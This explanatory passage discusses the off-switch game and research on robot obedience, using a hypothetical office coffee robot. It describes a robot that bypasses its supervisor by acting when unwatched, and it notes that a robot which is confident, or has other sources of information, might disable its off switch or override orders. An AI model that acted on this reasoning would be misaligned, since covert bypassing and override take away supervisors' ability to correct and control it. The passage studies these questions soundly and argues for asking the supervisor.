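If a robot is certain of what it should do, asking a person who might be wrong can't improve its decision and might make it worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is certain that it should drive there safely, and the child can't judge whether it is driving safely, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

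The trust-aware coffee robot is in a similar position in its own model. It is certain that its map is right, and the supervisor's false map leads them to stop good plans. In the off-switch game, a robot in this position also does better by bypassing the person. The coffee robot bypasses its supervisor without disabling anything, by taking its shortcut when the supervisor probably isn't looking. If its certainty is misplaced, the argument for bypassing the supervisor fails.

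Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

gain from waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The slope s is the rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, averaged over the robot's belief. If the person's choices don't depend on the action's value, s is zero and the robot gains nothing by waiting.

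A designer has to limit the robot's uncertainty. In simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, since a robot that is too certain has less reason to let people switch it off and one that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful.

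The game also leaves out any loss from interrupting the supervisor. In the first row of the table, waiting gains 5 units if the supervisor never errs, so the robot should not ask if the interruption would lose more than that. In the game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

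### When to obey an order

The off-switch game lets the person veto one action, but a supervisor may also tell the robot exactly what to do. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order from a person at each step and decides whether to follow it. The robot tries to infer from the orders what the person wants. If the person always gives the best order, the best robot always obeys, but if the person sometimes errs, a robot with a correct model of the person can do better by sometimes disobeying. For example, if a supervisor orders the quiet route nine times and then the noisy one in similar conditions, the tenth order may be a slip.

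This advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose three routes take 6, 9 and 12 steps, and the robot considers only length. The supervisor orders the 9-step route. Someone who prefers short routes would choose 6 steps, and someone who prefers long ones would choose 12, so the robot finds no preference that explains the order, and it disobeys. But the order was right, because the floor on the 6-step route is wet and the 9-step route is the shortest dry one.

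In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out features that matter to people obeyed too rarely, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they would have with a correct model, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what matters to people should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

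They also gave the robot a way to check whether its model is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first it received. With the method they used to estimate preferences, a robot with a complete model should follow nearly every first order. If the robot would have refused many of the ten, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

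Like the trust-aware robot, this robot obeys at first, but it does so to check whether its own judgment is good enough to act on, rather than to change the supervisor's behavior. The check can still miss a problem. If the floor was dry for the first ten orders, the robot would have no sign that wet floors matter.

### Choosing a method and overriding an instruction

Every order in this model names an action, so the robot can't choose its own method without disobeying. Office supervisors usually name a goal instead. If a supervisor asks a robot to bring coffee to the meeting room and it goes through the passage, it may surprise them, but it does what they asked. If they have also told it to stay out of the passage, it disobeys them by going that way, even if the passage is clear and the coffee arrives sooner. The explicability score doesn't distinguish these cases, because a supervisor whose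 map shows the passage as blocked would give the trip the same score in both.

Letting a robot choose its method and letting it override an instruction require different evidence. A record of unexpected routes that worked and did no harm supports letting it choose its method. Before letting it override instructions, the supervisor needs to know how often the robot is right when the two of them disagree. Suppose they disagreed on 5 of 100 errands and the robot turned out to be right each time. At 95 percent confidence, the robot could still be wrong in up to 45 percent of disagreements, and the 95 errands on which they agreed don't lower that limit.

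Wrongly letting a robot override instructions is also harder to correct than wrongly letting it choose its routes. If the robot may only choose routes, a supervisor can still rule one out or stop a trip. A robot that may override instructions might ignore both commands.

Sometimes an instruction rests on a false belief. The supervisor may have ruled out the passage only because the old map shows it as blocked. The robot can report that the passage is clear and ask whether the instruction still holds, which takes the supervisor a few seconds. The supervisor may then withdraw the instruction, or there may be another reason to stay out, such as a meeting next door. Until the supervisor answers, the robot can take the long way, which adds 6 units.

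A robot can't always ask what people want, and some people shouldn't control it. Milli and colleagues write that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. The owner can decide in advance whose commands count, so that a car that ignores the child is still following the owner's instructions.
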